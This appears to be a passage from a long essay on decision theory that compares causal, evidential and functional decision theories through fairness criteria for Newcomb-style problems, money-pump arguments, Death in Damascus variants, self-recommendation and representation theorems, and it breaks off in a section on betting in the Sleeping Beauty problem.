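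Greene's experiments already assume that the players have accurate beliefs. He also requires that they have unlimited powers of calculation and that the problem be "theory-extensional", meaning that the rules for gains and losses make no essential reference to the theory people use. He argues that a demon who kills followers of CDT provides no evidence against CDT, just as a flu treatment doesn't become ineffective because somebody poisons all the patients who receive it.

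The condition about accurate beliefs is the least controversial. In an example from the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, someone tells the player that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT all lose, while "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends, wins.

Newcomb's problem, as people usually tell it, passes all three rules. The predictor acts on its forecast of the choice, so a woman who leaves the thousand because she dislikes transparent boxes gets the same million as one who leaves it because she accepts EDT. Nozick's original version doesn't quite pass, because in a footnote he has the predictor leave the closed box empty if it forecasts that the player will decide by tossing a coin. Two people who both take one box can then receive different amounts because of how they decided. Yudkowsky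 fixes this by stipulating that the predictor is equally accurate whatever method the player uses.

A predictor who reads the player's theory and pays based on it fails all three rules. The being who rewards a choice in some other problem fails Yudkowsky's rule and the one he shares with Soares. But it seems to pass Greene's rule as worded, because a choice in another problem isn't a theory.

Taken literally, the two stricter rules exclude too much. In the smoking lesion problem, whether a smoker gets cancer depends on her lesion, not her behaviour, so the problem would count as unfair, although Yudkowsky and Soares use it against EDT. A problem about choosing a medicine that suits one's blood type would be unfair too. They presumably mean to treat such facts as circumstances, like the weather. But then they need another way to tell a circumstance from a feature that makes a problem unfair,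 because circumstances aren't part of her behaviour either.

The same rules also allow problems they should exclude, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may escape. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the game is rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare her result with that of Carl, a causal theorist, in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. Their claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in every fair problem therefore depends on a notion of fairness that nobody has made precise.

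### A player who can outthink the predictor

Another case, which writers on decision theory call "agent simulates predictor", is harder to classify. A comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* dates a post about it to 2011. It is Newcomb's problem with a player who has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't fully simulate her, so it has to reason about her in general terms. She can simulate the predictor, so she can work out what it forecast, and whether the closed box is full, before she chooses.

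This advantage can leave her worse off. Once she knows what the box contains, she may reason like someone facing two transparent boxes and take both. The predictor needs little computing power to predict that a player like her will do this, so it leaves the box empty. She gets $1,000, while a less capable player who takes one box out of habit gets $1 million.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a bargaining game with the same feature. Two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they named. Otherwise neither receives anything. One player predicts the other perfectly, and the other knows it. The weaker predictor can therefore name 9. The stronger one foresees this, and its best reply is to name 1.

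Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to what people choose, not how they choose it. *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* doubts that this defence extends to the weak predictor, because that predictor is reliable only for players whose procedures are simple enough. It may forecast a simple one-boxer correctly and a complicated one-boxer wrongly. If so, two people who choose alike can receive different amounts, and the problem isn't decision-determined. Greene's rule gives no clear answer, because complexity isn't a theory but some theories take much more calculation to follow than others.

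One could defend Newcomb's problem as fair by imagining many rounds in which the predictor learns from experience. Eventually it predicts a clever player's choices correctly, however she reasons. From then on her winnings depend only on her habits, and if she keeps taking both boxes, that habit alone explains why she wins less.

She may also have an excuse if she and the predictor both reason by formal proof. To be sure that the forecast matches her choice, she would have to know that the predictor's proof system is consistent, and she doesn't. The comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* says one could therefore argue for taking both boxes, but still calls it worrying that she can prove that one box would bring her nothing and can't prove that it would bring her a million.

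Excluding problems in which the predictor is more accurate about simple people than complicated ones would favor any theory whose followers think hard. It would also exclude many real situations, because people find simple characters easier to read. If a fair predictor must be equally accurate about everyone, few human predictors are fair, and results from fair problems would be a poor guide to how well the theories work among people.

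### Counting only the effects of acts

Causal theorists can also define a class of problems that suits them, which Yudkowsky calls "action-determined". In these problems, the procedure that works out the payoffs may depend only on what the player has already done. A vending machine fits this description. Newcomb's problem doesn't, because the predictor decides whether to fill the box before the player has done anything.

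Yudkowsky grants that no theory can beat CDT on these problems. FDT only ties with CDT, since followers of both make the same choices there. If we also admit the smoking lesion problem, on the grounds that the lesion is bad luck, the usual reading of EDT falls behind. If we then add Schwarz's requirement that we compare people who are already in the same situation, however they got there, CDT also beats FDT. Among people who see two full transparent boxes, followers of CDT leave with $1,001,000 and followers of FDT with $1,000,000.

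The rules sort the cases like this:

| | Decision-determined | Fair (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Theory-extensional (Greene) | Action-determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictor pays by theory | No | No | No | No |
| Predictor pays by choice in another problem | No | No | Apparently | No |
| Agent simulates predictor | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unclear | No |

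The wider class, decision-determined problems, also has a winner. Yudkowsky imagines a player called Gloria who knows exactly how such a problem works. She calculates the average payoff for each kind of chooser she could be, then chooses as the kind with the highest average does. Nobody can do better than Gloria, because the payoffs depend only on what kind of chooser a player is. Yudkowsky says at this stage that he has constructed her but has not yet claimed that she is rational.

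CDT is unbeatable on the class of problems where payoffs depend only on acts, and Gloria is unbeatable on the class where they depend only on what kind of chooser one is. In both classes, payoffs can depend on exactly the things that followers of the winning theory are supposed to consider. Each victory follows from the definition of the class, so the case for either theory depends on the reason for choosing its class.

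Yudkowsky chooses the wider class for two reasons. First, every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so a theory that handles every problem in the wider class also handles every problem in the narrower one. Second, people do treat one another according to what they expect them to do. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, wants to be paid for the ride and isn't rewarding irrationality.

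A causal theorist can answer that Newcomb's predictor attaches a side effect to decision-making that is unrelated to the purpose of making decisions. If somebody paid people for believing that the sky is green, the believers would get rich, but nobody would conclude that they had a better theory of evidence. The hitchhiker shows that payments for being a certain kind of chooser are common, but not that they measure how well people choose. People also reward one another for their reasons. A host who learns that a guest came only after calculating the benefits may not invite him again, although he behaved the same as any other guest. If being common in real life made a problem fair, the host's case would be fair too, even though it breaks all three rules.

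### Newcomb's Revenge

The dispute over fairness resumed in 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT on the forum LessWrong and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replied. The reply calls one of the blogger's cases "Newcomb's Revenge." In this case, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if it forecasts that the player would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The player may also take another $1,000, and everyone does. Followers of CDT leave with $1,001,000 and followers of FDT with $1,000.

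Yudkowsky and Soares had mentioned nearly the same case in 2017 as an example of a problem that proves nothing. The blogger used the case to argue that Newcomb's problem is no fairer, because it also makes a person's money depend on her judgement in a decision problem.

The reply defends FDT with four rules. The player makes decisions, and predictors can simulate her perfectly. She knows everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations of her might exist. Predictors can see what she would do but not which theory she follows. Under these rules, a follower of FDT who seems to face the ordinary Newcomb's problem knows that she may be a simulation inside Newcomb's Revenge, so she takes both boxes, and the real player collects $1,001,000.

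A commenter objected that this defeats the predictor's purpose. The predictor wants to know what the player would do in the ordinary problem, so the simulated player must believe she is in it. If she knows that the real player faces Newcomb's Revenge, she can infer from the words "this is Newcomb's problem" that she is the simulation. This objection seems right. But the reply doesn't need its rule about knowledge, because the payoff in Newcomb's Revenge depends on behaviour in a different dilemma, and Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already excludes such problems.

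A causal theorist may still ask why the difference matters, since in both problems nothing the player does now will change what is in the box. The problems differ because the forecast in Newcomb's problem is about the choice she is making, which is decisive on FDT but irrelevant on CDT. Another commenter made a similar point by offering a rival definition of fairness. On this definition, Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor punishes people for taking the most useful option, and an option's usefulness depends on what it causes.

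FDT may not even beat CDT under the four rules. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation that the player can't distinguish from reality. As another commenter noticed, a causal theorist with accurate beliefs must then allow that she might be in the simulation, in which case taking one box *would* cause the million to be there. Let *s* be the probability that she is the simulated player, and suppose that she cares about what the real player wins. One-boxing gains *s* × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − *s*) × $1,000, so it is better whenever *s* is above about one in a thousand. If *s* is one half, she takes one box, as a follower of FDT does.

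### How much should each problem count?

Even if there is a satisfactory rule for choosing test problems, there might be no single best theory. Greene suspects that no theory is best across every problem his conditions admit, though he calls this an open question. He doesn't think this undermines his approach, because we can ask which act is best in a given situation even though no act is best in all of them. Likewise, he thinks a theory is a better guide to rationality to the extent that it outperforms others in the problems under study. Comparing theories across several kinds of problem then requires deciding how much weight to give each kind.

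Consider a world with two kinds of disputed problem, Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor and the smoking lesion. In the lesion problem, cancer strikes followers of every theory equally often, so it cancels out and leaves only the $1,000 that smoking is worth. The average scores are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| EDT, usual reading | $990,000 | $0 |
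| FDT | $990,000 | $1,000 |

If a share *w* of the cases involve a predictor, EDT averages more than CDT when *w* × $979,000 exceeds (1 − *w*) × $1,000, which happens when *w* is above one in 980. With 5 predictor cases in 10,000, CDT averages $1,005 and EDT $495. With 20, CDT averages $1,020 and EDT $1,980. The break-even share also depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is only 51 percent accurate, EDT's advantage in Newcomb's problem shrinks to $19,000, and predictors must appear in more than one case in 20 for EDT to average more.

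FDT is never behind in this table, so its supporters needn't care about the weights if these are the only two problems. The weights matter once Newcomb's Revenge is added. With perfect predictors, FDT earns $999,000 more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 less in Newcomb's Revenge, so it comes out ahead only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more common.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers with a mirror image, "Newcomb's Apology", in which the predictor pays the million only to people who would take one box in the ordinary problem. Here FDT earns $1,000,000 more than CDT, so the two strange problems cancel if they have equal weight. Theory-reading predictors cancel too, since for each one who pays followers of CDT we can imagine another who pays followers of FDT. That leaves only the fair problems for comparing the two theories.

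A problem and its mirror image cancel only if they get equal weight, and being able to imagine the mirror image is a weak reason to expect it to come up as often as the original. By the same method, one could cancel Newcomb's problem against a predictor who fills the box for people it expects to take both. FDT's supporters would correctly object that they would take both boxes there. Their objection shows that problems with symmetrical descriptions need not have symmetrical results.

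Weights could instead reflect how often people face each kind of problem. A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* wondered why Newcomb's problem is so central to the discussion if it hardly ever occurs, since a theory might do badly on it but better on the problems people actually have. Another replied that people constantly face weaker versions of it, because others treat them according to their character, meaning an estimate of what they would do.

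Counting the cases requires deciding how to classify each one. Suppose a driver judges from a traveller's face whether she will pay. One commenter on the 2026 exchange argued that FDT doesn't recommend paying such a driver, because reading a face isn't running the traveller's decision procedure, and her expression merely accompanies her decision, as the lesion accompanies smoking. The reply's author thought that another human probably predicts well enough for FDT to recommend paying. The two agree on every observable fact of the encounter but would put it in different columns of the table.

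The frequencies also change in response to what people do. *How can we compare decision theories?* includes a commenter's parable in which a scientist watches someone play 100 rounds of paper, stone and scissors. He counts 35 papers, 32 stones and 33 scissors, so he recommends always playing scissors. This works until the opponent notices and switches to stone. Similarly, if everyone adopted a theory that recommends paying blackmailers, there would be more blackmail, and the weights used to choose the theory would no longer be accurate.

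### What a tournament could settle

Computer simulations could do the arithmetic for any mixture of problems and would force people to state their theories exactly. One commenter on the 2026 exchange conceded that many of the interesting problems rely on the "spirit of FDT", which nobody has formalised well. Anyone entering FDT in a tournament would have to write code that decides when a predictor counts as running the player's procedure. A single fair problem in which FDT lost would refute the claim that it never loses on a fair problem.

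Real tournaments between programs show how much the format matters. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast episode about programs that can read each other's code, host Daniel Filan recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament between such programs. Many entrants searched the opponent's code for a particular line of text that meant "I will cooperate with you", then cooperated if they found it and betrayed the opponent if they didn't. Filan thinks this doesn't quite make sense on reflection, but that such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent.

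Suppose each program gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If 40 percent of opponents use the line and the rest always betray, a program that uses it averages $400,600 a match. A program without the line never gets more than $1,000, however well it reasons, because every opponent betrays it. This contest is unfair by the rules above, because each program responds to the other's text and not to what the other would do.

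If the organisers forbid programs to read each other's code, no program can predict another, so betrayal always pays $1,000 more against a given opponent, and CDT can't lose unless the contest pairs programs with their own copies. If they instead let programs respond only to what the opponent would do, two programs that each wait for the other's choice never finish. Any rule that avoids this involves a decision about how predictors work, which is what the theories disagree about.

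The organisers would also have to decide how many problems of each kind to include. CDT would finish ahead of EDT if there were 2,000 lesion problems for every Newcomb problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor, but behind if there were 500.

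## Can a theory be convicted by its own standards?

A tournament needs rules from outside the theories it ranks. A critic could instead test a theory by standards its own supporters accept. For example, nobody on any side of Newcomb's problem thinks it wise to pay money for nothing. If someone could reliably get a theory's followers to do that, its supporters could hardly object that the test relied on a standard they reject.

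### Paying for nothing

Suppose a woman would pay a dollar to swap a banana for an apple, a dollar to swap an apple for a pear, and a dollar to swap a pear for a banana. A trader can take three dollars from her and leave her with the banana she started with. This is a money pump, a set of offers that someone accepts one by one even though accepting them foreseeably loses money. A Dutch book is a money pump made of bets. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) explains that people who use such arguments condemn an attitude by the choices it leads to, without examining the attitude directly.

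Newcomb's problem isn't a money pump for causal theorists. The two-boxer usually leaves $1,000 richer, and since she expects the opaque box to be empty, she wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where she loses money even though she could have avoided any loss.

In the "Adversarial Offer", a seller sells two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. Both know that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

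The box a buyer chooses holds money only if the forecast was wrong. She therefore pays $1 for an average return of 75 cents, an average loss of 25 cents. According to EDT, she should keep her dollar.

A causal theorist asks how likely each box is to be full whatever she does now. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> be her probabilities that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 or neither. Then:

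- Box 1 is full with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>
- Box 2 is full with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>

These add up to 1 + *p*<sub>0</sub>, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The corresponding box is worth at least $1.50 to her. She expects to gain at least 50 cents, so she buys it.

A causal theorist may object that the 25-cent loss is an average over buyers, which she refused to count in the riches argument. She has weaker grounds for refusing here, because her own causal reckoning also counts against her choice. Once she has bought box 1, she thinks it is probably empty, so she calculates that buying box 2 would have gained her at least $1.25 on average and buying nothing would have saved her 25 cents. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never has to concede that the other choice would have left her better off, even after noticing what she has chosen.

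Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise that the two sides dispute what "expected loss" means, so they also construct a case in which the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday, and she foresees, as an onlooker would, that she will buy a box that will probably be empty. She expects to lose 25 cents, so she pays the 20, although refusing both offers would have cost her nothing. Someone who used EDT on Monday and knew that she would use CDT on Tuesday would pay too, so the problem is the purchase that CDT recommends on Tuesday.

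### What a causal theorist can reply

She can point out that she also changes her mind in Newcomb's problem, where she would commit to one box before the forecast but takes both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this as a defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast comes between the two decisions and ends her influence over the closed box. In the sale, the forecast has already been made by Monday, and she learns nothing relevant before Tuesday. Her view changes only because she predicts the purchase on Monday and chooses it on Tuesday.

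She can still deny that her views on the two days have to agree. Van Fraassen's principle is that one should already hold the beliefs one foresees coming to hold. There is a Dutch book argument for it, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* cites many compelling counterexamples. Someone who knows that three glasses of wine will make her sure she can drive shouldn't be sure of it now, even if a bookmaker could profit from the difference. But that is because wine impairs her judgement. The buyer's judgement is no more impaired on Tuesday than on Monday, and CDT is meant to be the right way to choose on both days.

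The buyer might also doubt that anyone could predict her. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller needs to be only slightly better than chance. If the forecasts are right 55 percent of the time, the seller can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still thinks one of them is worth at least $1.05, but the box she takes holds 94.5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

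Choosing a box by tossing a coin would help if the seller can't predict the result, because the buyer would then find money at least half the time. But CDT gives her no reason to prefer the coin to whichever box she thinks is more likely to be full. If the seller can see her toss the coin and empties both boxes when she does, CDT even gives her a reason not to toss it.

Another way out is for the buyer to stop using a single set of probabilities. Suppose she considers several sets reasonable, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. She then buys neither box, but still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, since that is $1,000 better on every set. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, similarly argues that a causal theorist who dislikes risk can decline such offers, but adds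 that a case of Ahmed's shows risk aversion can't be the whole answer.

This repair keeps two-boxing but gives up ordinary expected utility, which most people understood to be part of CDT. The sale is therefore a serious problem for the standard theory and a less serious one for the idea that only effects matter.

Ahmed also describes a betting problem that needs no predictor. A woman who believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything must choose between two bets on *P*, the statement that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

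| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better in both columns, and nothing she does now affects the past, so CDT seems to recommend it. But if she takes Bet 1, *P* is false, so she is certain to lose a dollar when she could have won one. The argument assumes that if she had chosen differently, the past would have been the same. If determinism is true, either the past or the laws would have been different, and causal theorists disagree about which to hold fixed. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT against related cases by treating the laws themselves as a kind of predictor.

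### The coin that Death can't foresee

Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, in which a man can pay $1 to let an unpredictable coin choose his city, uses the same arithmetic as the boxes. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, work it out for a man who values his life at $1,000. If he gives probability *p* to Death's being in Damascus, staying there is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000 and going to Aleppo is worth *p* × $1,000. These add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more. The coin gives him an even chance of missing Death wherever Death is, so it is worth $499 after the fee. On CDT, then, the coin is never the best choice, although he knows that he will certainly die without it.

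Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, a blog post that shares its title with Ahmed's paper, replies that this reasoning stops too early. Because leaning towards either city makes the other look safer, the man may end up perfectly undecided, and then something in him has to break the tie. Much depends on whether Death can foresee that too. Schwarz counts survival as 10 and death as 0, and writes *d* for the price of the coin. On this first analysis, the average results are:

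| What Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz finds that in Ahmed's story (third row), CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided, because the man would then be sure to die and any definite choice would look better. But if he were sure that he would pay for the coin, going straight to Aleppo would look slightly better than paying. So he wouldn't be content with any choice once he had settled on it. Schwarz finds this awkward and suggests that a further rule might pick the coin as the best of the unstable options.

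He also asks what the man should do if using the coin meant losing his arms. On EDT, the man should use it even at a very high price (anything below $500, on Levinstein and Soares's figures). But if he is resigned to using it, he believes that Death is equally likely to be in either city, and he could walk to Aleppo with his arms and the same chance of survival. This makes using the coin look less obviously right. An evidential theorist will say that he can hold that belief about Death only as long as he is going to use the coin.

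Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, which picks the best of the choices that remain attractive once one has settled on them, does avoid another trap set by Ahmed. In it, a woman decides whether to press a button. Pressing costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press, and gains her $1 if not. She can then take a bet that pays 50 cents if the forecast was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. Once she has chosen, the bet looks good. But if she presses and bets, she loses 50 cents whatever the forecast was.

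In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz notes that a woman who has settled on not pressing the button expects to gain 50 cents and has no reason to change her mind, while one who has settled on pressing it expects to lose 50 cents. So not pressing is the best stable choice, though a more permissive causal theory may allow her to press. Looking for a stable choice doesn't help with the boxes for sale, because a buyer sure of taking one box prefers the other, and someone sure of taking neither expects both to be full.

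Levinstein and Soares also describe a case in which every standard version of CDT gives the same advice. The man can now pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus as well. If he dies there, he gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
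| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than going to either city, wherever Death is, so no causal theorist can recommend it. Yet climbers end up with $500, and everyone else ends up with nothing. The changes that rule out every escape have turned the case back into Newcomb's problem, in which one option is worse in every state of the world, yet the people who take it end up better off. A causal theorist who wasn't persuaded by the million dollars in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to be persuaded here.

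### Two professors

Some of these cases rely less on arithmetic than on the intuition that no sensible person would act that way. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short comic play, shows that both theories can look foolish in this way.

Professor Causey works in a building where each electrical outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks the person either way, but slightly worse if they keep away. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody, and it plays a pleasant tune if touched. Causey sticks his finger in every outlet he passes, to reduce the shocks he gets, and screams each time. Nobody has ever heard the tune. The building's cats soon learn to keep away, and the freshmen never touch the outlets, so both stay safe.

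Professor Evidentia then prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor, Ms. Neutra, for Neutra's own good. Last week a device forecast whether Evidentia would fire, and it gave Neutra 20 shocks only if it forecast that she wouldn't. Evidentia therefore expects Neutra to get a total of one shock if she fires and 20 if she doesn't. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week and tries to tell her, but Evidentia covers her ears because either answer would make firing seem pointless. She would then not fire, which would be evidence that Neutra got the 20 shocks.

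The device turns out to have scanned the wrong person, so Neutra gets the gun and Evidentia becomes the target. Evidentia hopes Neutra won't fire, even though she agrees that firing would now be both kind and rational.

Neutra thinks both professors are mad. They answer that the outlets and the stun gun pose the same decision problem and differ only in their details, and they ask her under which rule both professors could be wrong. FDT is not such a rule, since under it one should leave the outlets alone and fire the gun.

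Neither professor has made a mistake by the standards of their own theory. Causey can say that each time he touched an outlet, he would have got a worse shock by keeping his hands in his pockets. Evidentia can say that she and Neutra want the same thing but have different evidence.

Elga agrees that the two problems are the same, and suspects that surface details mislead us in at least one of them. For instance, we may still think the outlets could be ordinary ones. If the professors gave that possibility enough weight, both would be acting irrationally by their own theories. He concludes that anyone who defends CDT or EDT also has to explain why the intuitions against their theory are wrong.

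### Taking money from evidential theorists

Levinstein and Soares describe a scheme aimed at EDT, called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it is true, forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
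- The house has termites, and she won't pay.

She gets the letter. On EDT, she should pay, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. On both CDT and FDT, she should refuse, because paying would not affect whether it has them.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a similar scheme against a share-trading program that assigns a ruinous scandal a probability of 0.4 percent. If termites have the same probability, a homeowner who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, and loses an average of $996 to the scheme. A homeowner who would refuse pays nothing and has termites just as often. Before any letter arrives, even EDT recommends committing to refuse, since the expected loss is $4,000 with the commitment and $4,996 without it.

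An evidential theorist can deny that what looked best before the letter arrived should determine what she does afterward. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's criterion, this is a better excuse than the causal buyer has, because the homeowner learns something new when the letter arrives, while the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday. She still loses the money, and a blackmailer could repeat the scheme with every homeowner who reasons this way.

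Other pumps are aimed at EDT, including Wells's game, in which Eva pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light, and the one in Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017). Some critics object that money-pump arguments would also condemn expected utility theory, since an infinite series of trades can exploit even people who conform to it. Gustafsson rejects this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* and uses pumps to defend the theory's basic rules. Even if he is right, the existence of a pump doesn't settle the choice between CDT and EDT, since each has at least one, so the choice depends on which excuses for being exploited one accepts.

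### Would its followers choose it again?

Another test is whether a theory would choose itself when used to decide which theory to follow. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised this question in 1982, and Meacham makes it precise. A theory is self-recommending, given an agent's beliefs and desires, if the strategy of following it in every decision she could face is among those it ranks highest.

A theory's failure by its own standards doesn't always count against it. Suppose a woman knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. "Always bet on heads" would serve her better than any theory that relies on her beliefs when she bets, but only because her memory will fail. Meacham therefore considers only people who expect to keep the same desires, learn from evidence in the ordinary way and stick to their theory.

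CDT still fails for some of them. A causal theorist who expects a 99 percent accurate predictor to scan her tomorrow would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself today to take one box, since one-boxers win that much more than two-boxers on average. Once the scan is over, the commitment can no longer affect the closed box and would cost her $1,000, so she would pay up to $1,000 to escape it.

EDT recommends the commitment even after the scan, because making it is still evidence that the box is full. But if the boxes are transparent, the evidential theorist wants to commit before she looks and then wants to be released from the commitment once she has looked. So EDT isn't self-recommending either.

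This kind of failure can occur over many small decisions as well as in a single forecast. In Meacham's version of Death in Damascus, the man starts halfway between Aleppo and Damascus, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall. He is tired and thirsty and wants to arrive soon, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside after dark. Each step towards Aleppo makes him think Death is there, so he turns back, and then the same happens on the way to Damascus. He dithers for four hours, although he could have foreseen this and would rather have spent the time in a tavern.

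Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne would defend the theory here as they did with Satan's apple, by blaming the man's inability to bind himself. Meacham shows that, when applied to the riches argument, this defense works for EDT in the transparent problem, because an evidential theorist who can bind herself does so before she looks and gets rich. It doesn't work for CDT if the predictor made its forecast before the causal theorist was born, since no commitment of hers could then affect the box. Causal theorists who accept the defense therefore lose one of their best replies to Ahmed.

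Meacham rejects the excuse anyway, comparing it to defending CDT in the Damascus case by saying that the man would be fine if he had a coin. The excuse would be fair if no theory could avoid these results without binding, but some theories can, including his own strategy-based one.

That theory easily passes the self-recommendation test because it recommends following the strategy it ranks highest from a person's initial point of view. Passing is therefore weak evidence in its favour. A rule of following one's horoscope would also pass if the horoscope advised people to keep following horoscopes.

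A causal theorist could repair CDT in a similar way, by always doing what she would earlier have bound herself to do. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version in which she would have bound herself just before the first decision in the story. In their example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under this rule she should take one box, but if nobody had offered her the peppermint, she should take two.

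Causal theorists can again deny the premise that the best theory to adopt is also the correct theory of what to do. That reply is harder to defend in the dithering man's case, because no predictor rewards or punishes his theory after he sets out, and his own steps waste the afternoon.

### Coherent preferences

One could also ask whether the preferences of a theory's followers are consistent with one another, rather than looking at what happens to those followers. The usual tool is a representation theorem, a proof that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, called axioms, she chooses as if she assigned a probability to each possibility and a utility to each outcome, and always picked the option with the highest expected utility. One common axiom, which the woman with the banana violates, is that someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*.

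EDT and CDT both have such a theorem, so neither side can use its own to show that the other is incoherent. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that supports Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility, now the standard form of EDT. The philosopher James Joyce proved one for CDT in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Joyce treats the two theories as variants of a more general one, in which a person supposes that she has performed an act and averages the outcomes under that supposition. Evidential theorists suppose the act by revising their beliefs as if they had learned of it, while causal theorists ask what would happen if they performed it. The general rules for supposing don't determine which kind to use.

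More specific axioms do favor one side. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage based his theorem partly on the sure-thing principle. Roughly, if you would prefer an option after learning that an event happened, and also after learning that it didn't, you should prefer that option before you find out. Eva breaks this rule in Wells's game. She would rather buy the box if she sees that the light is on, and also if she sees that it is off, but before seeing the light she would rather take the box for free.

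Jeffrey's theory has a different rule. If a piece of news could be true in either of two ways, its value has to lie between the values of those two ways. Eva obeys it. When she buys, the light is on a quarter of the time and off three-quarters of the time, and her averages are $3,000 and −$3,667:

0.25 × $3,000 + 0.75 × (−$3,667) ≈ −$2,000

When she takes the box for free, the proportions are reversed and the averages are $2,667 and −$4,000:

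0.75 × $2,667 + 0.25 × (−$4,000) ≈ $1,000

Each total lies between its two parts, as Jeffrey's rule requires, and the second total is larger than the first even though both of its parts are smaller. The sure-thing principle rules this out, because it ignores how the chance of each light varies with Eva's choice. Savage's framework assumes that a person's choice has no bearing on which event occurs. A causal theorist takes "no bearing" to mean no effect, so she applies the principle to the light and calls Eva incoherent. An evidential theorist takes it to mean no effect and no evidence, so she never accepted the principle for events that her own choice is evidence about.

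## Can bets or accuracy scores settle Sleeping Beauty?

Halfers and thirders disagree about a number, so their dispute looks easier to test than the one over Newcomb's problem. A Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/2 should apparently pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and one who gives it 1/3 should pay up to 33 cents. Philosophers have tried to test the two sides by working out which would lose money on such tickets and by scoring their stated probabilities against the coin.

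### One ticket, four prices

Suppose the researchers offer Beauty a ticket every time she wakes. It costs *c* and pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She can't tell one waking from another, so presumably she buys at every waking or at none. If she always buys, she gains 1 − *c* after heads and loses 2*c* after tails, when she holds two worthless tickets. Ex ante, meaning from before the experiment starts, the habit of buying is worth

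1/2 × (1 − *c*) − 1/2 × 2*c* = 1/2 − 3*c*/2

This is zero when *c* is 1/3, so anyone who pays more than 33 cents a ticket will lose money over many experiments.

The thirder's price comes out right because a Beauty who wakes twice pays twice. Suppose instead that after tails the researchers draw lots between Monday's ticket and Tuesday's, and refund the one that loses. Only one ticket per experiment now counts. The habit of buying is worth 1/2 − *c*, and the fair price is 1/2. (The researchers couldn't simply offer tickets on Mondays only, because the offer would tell her what day it was.)

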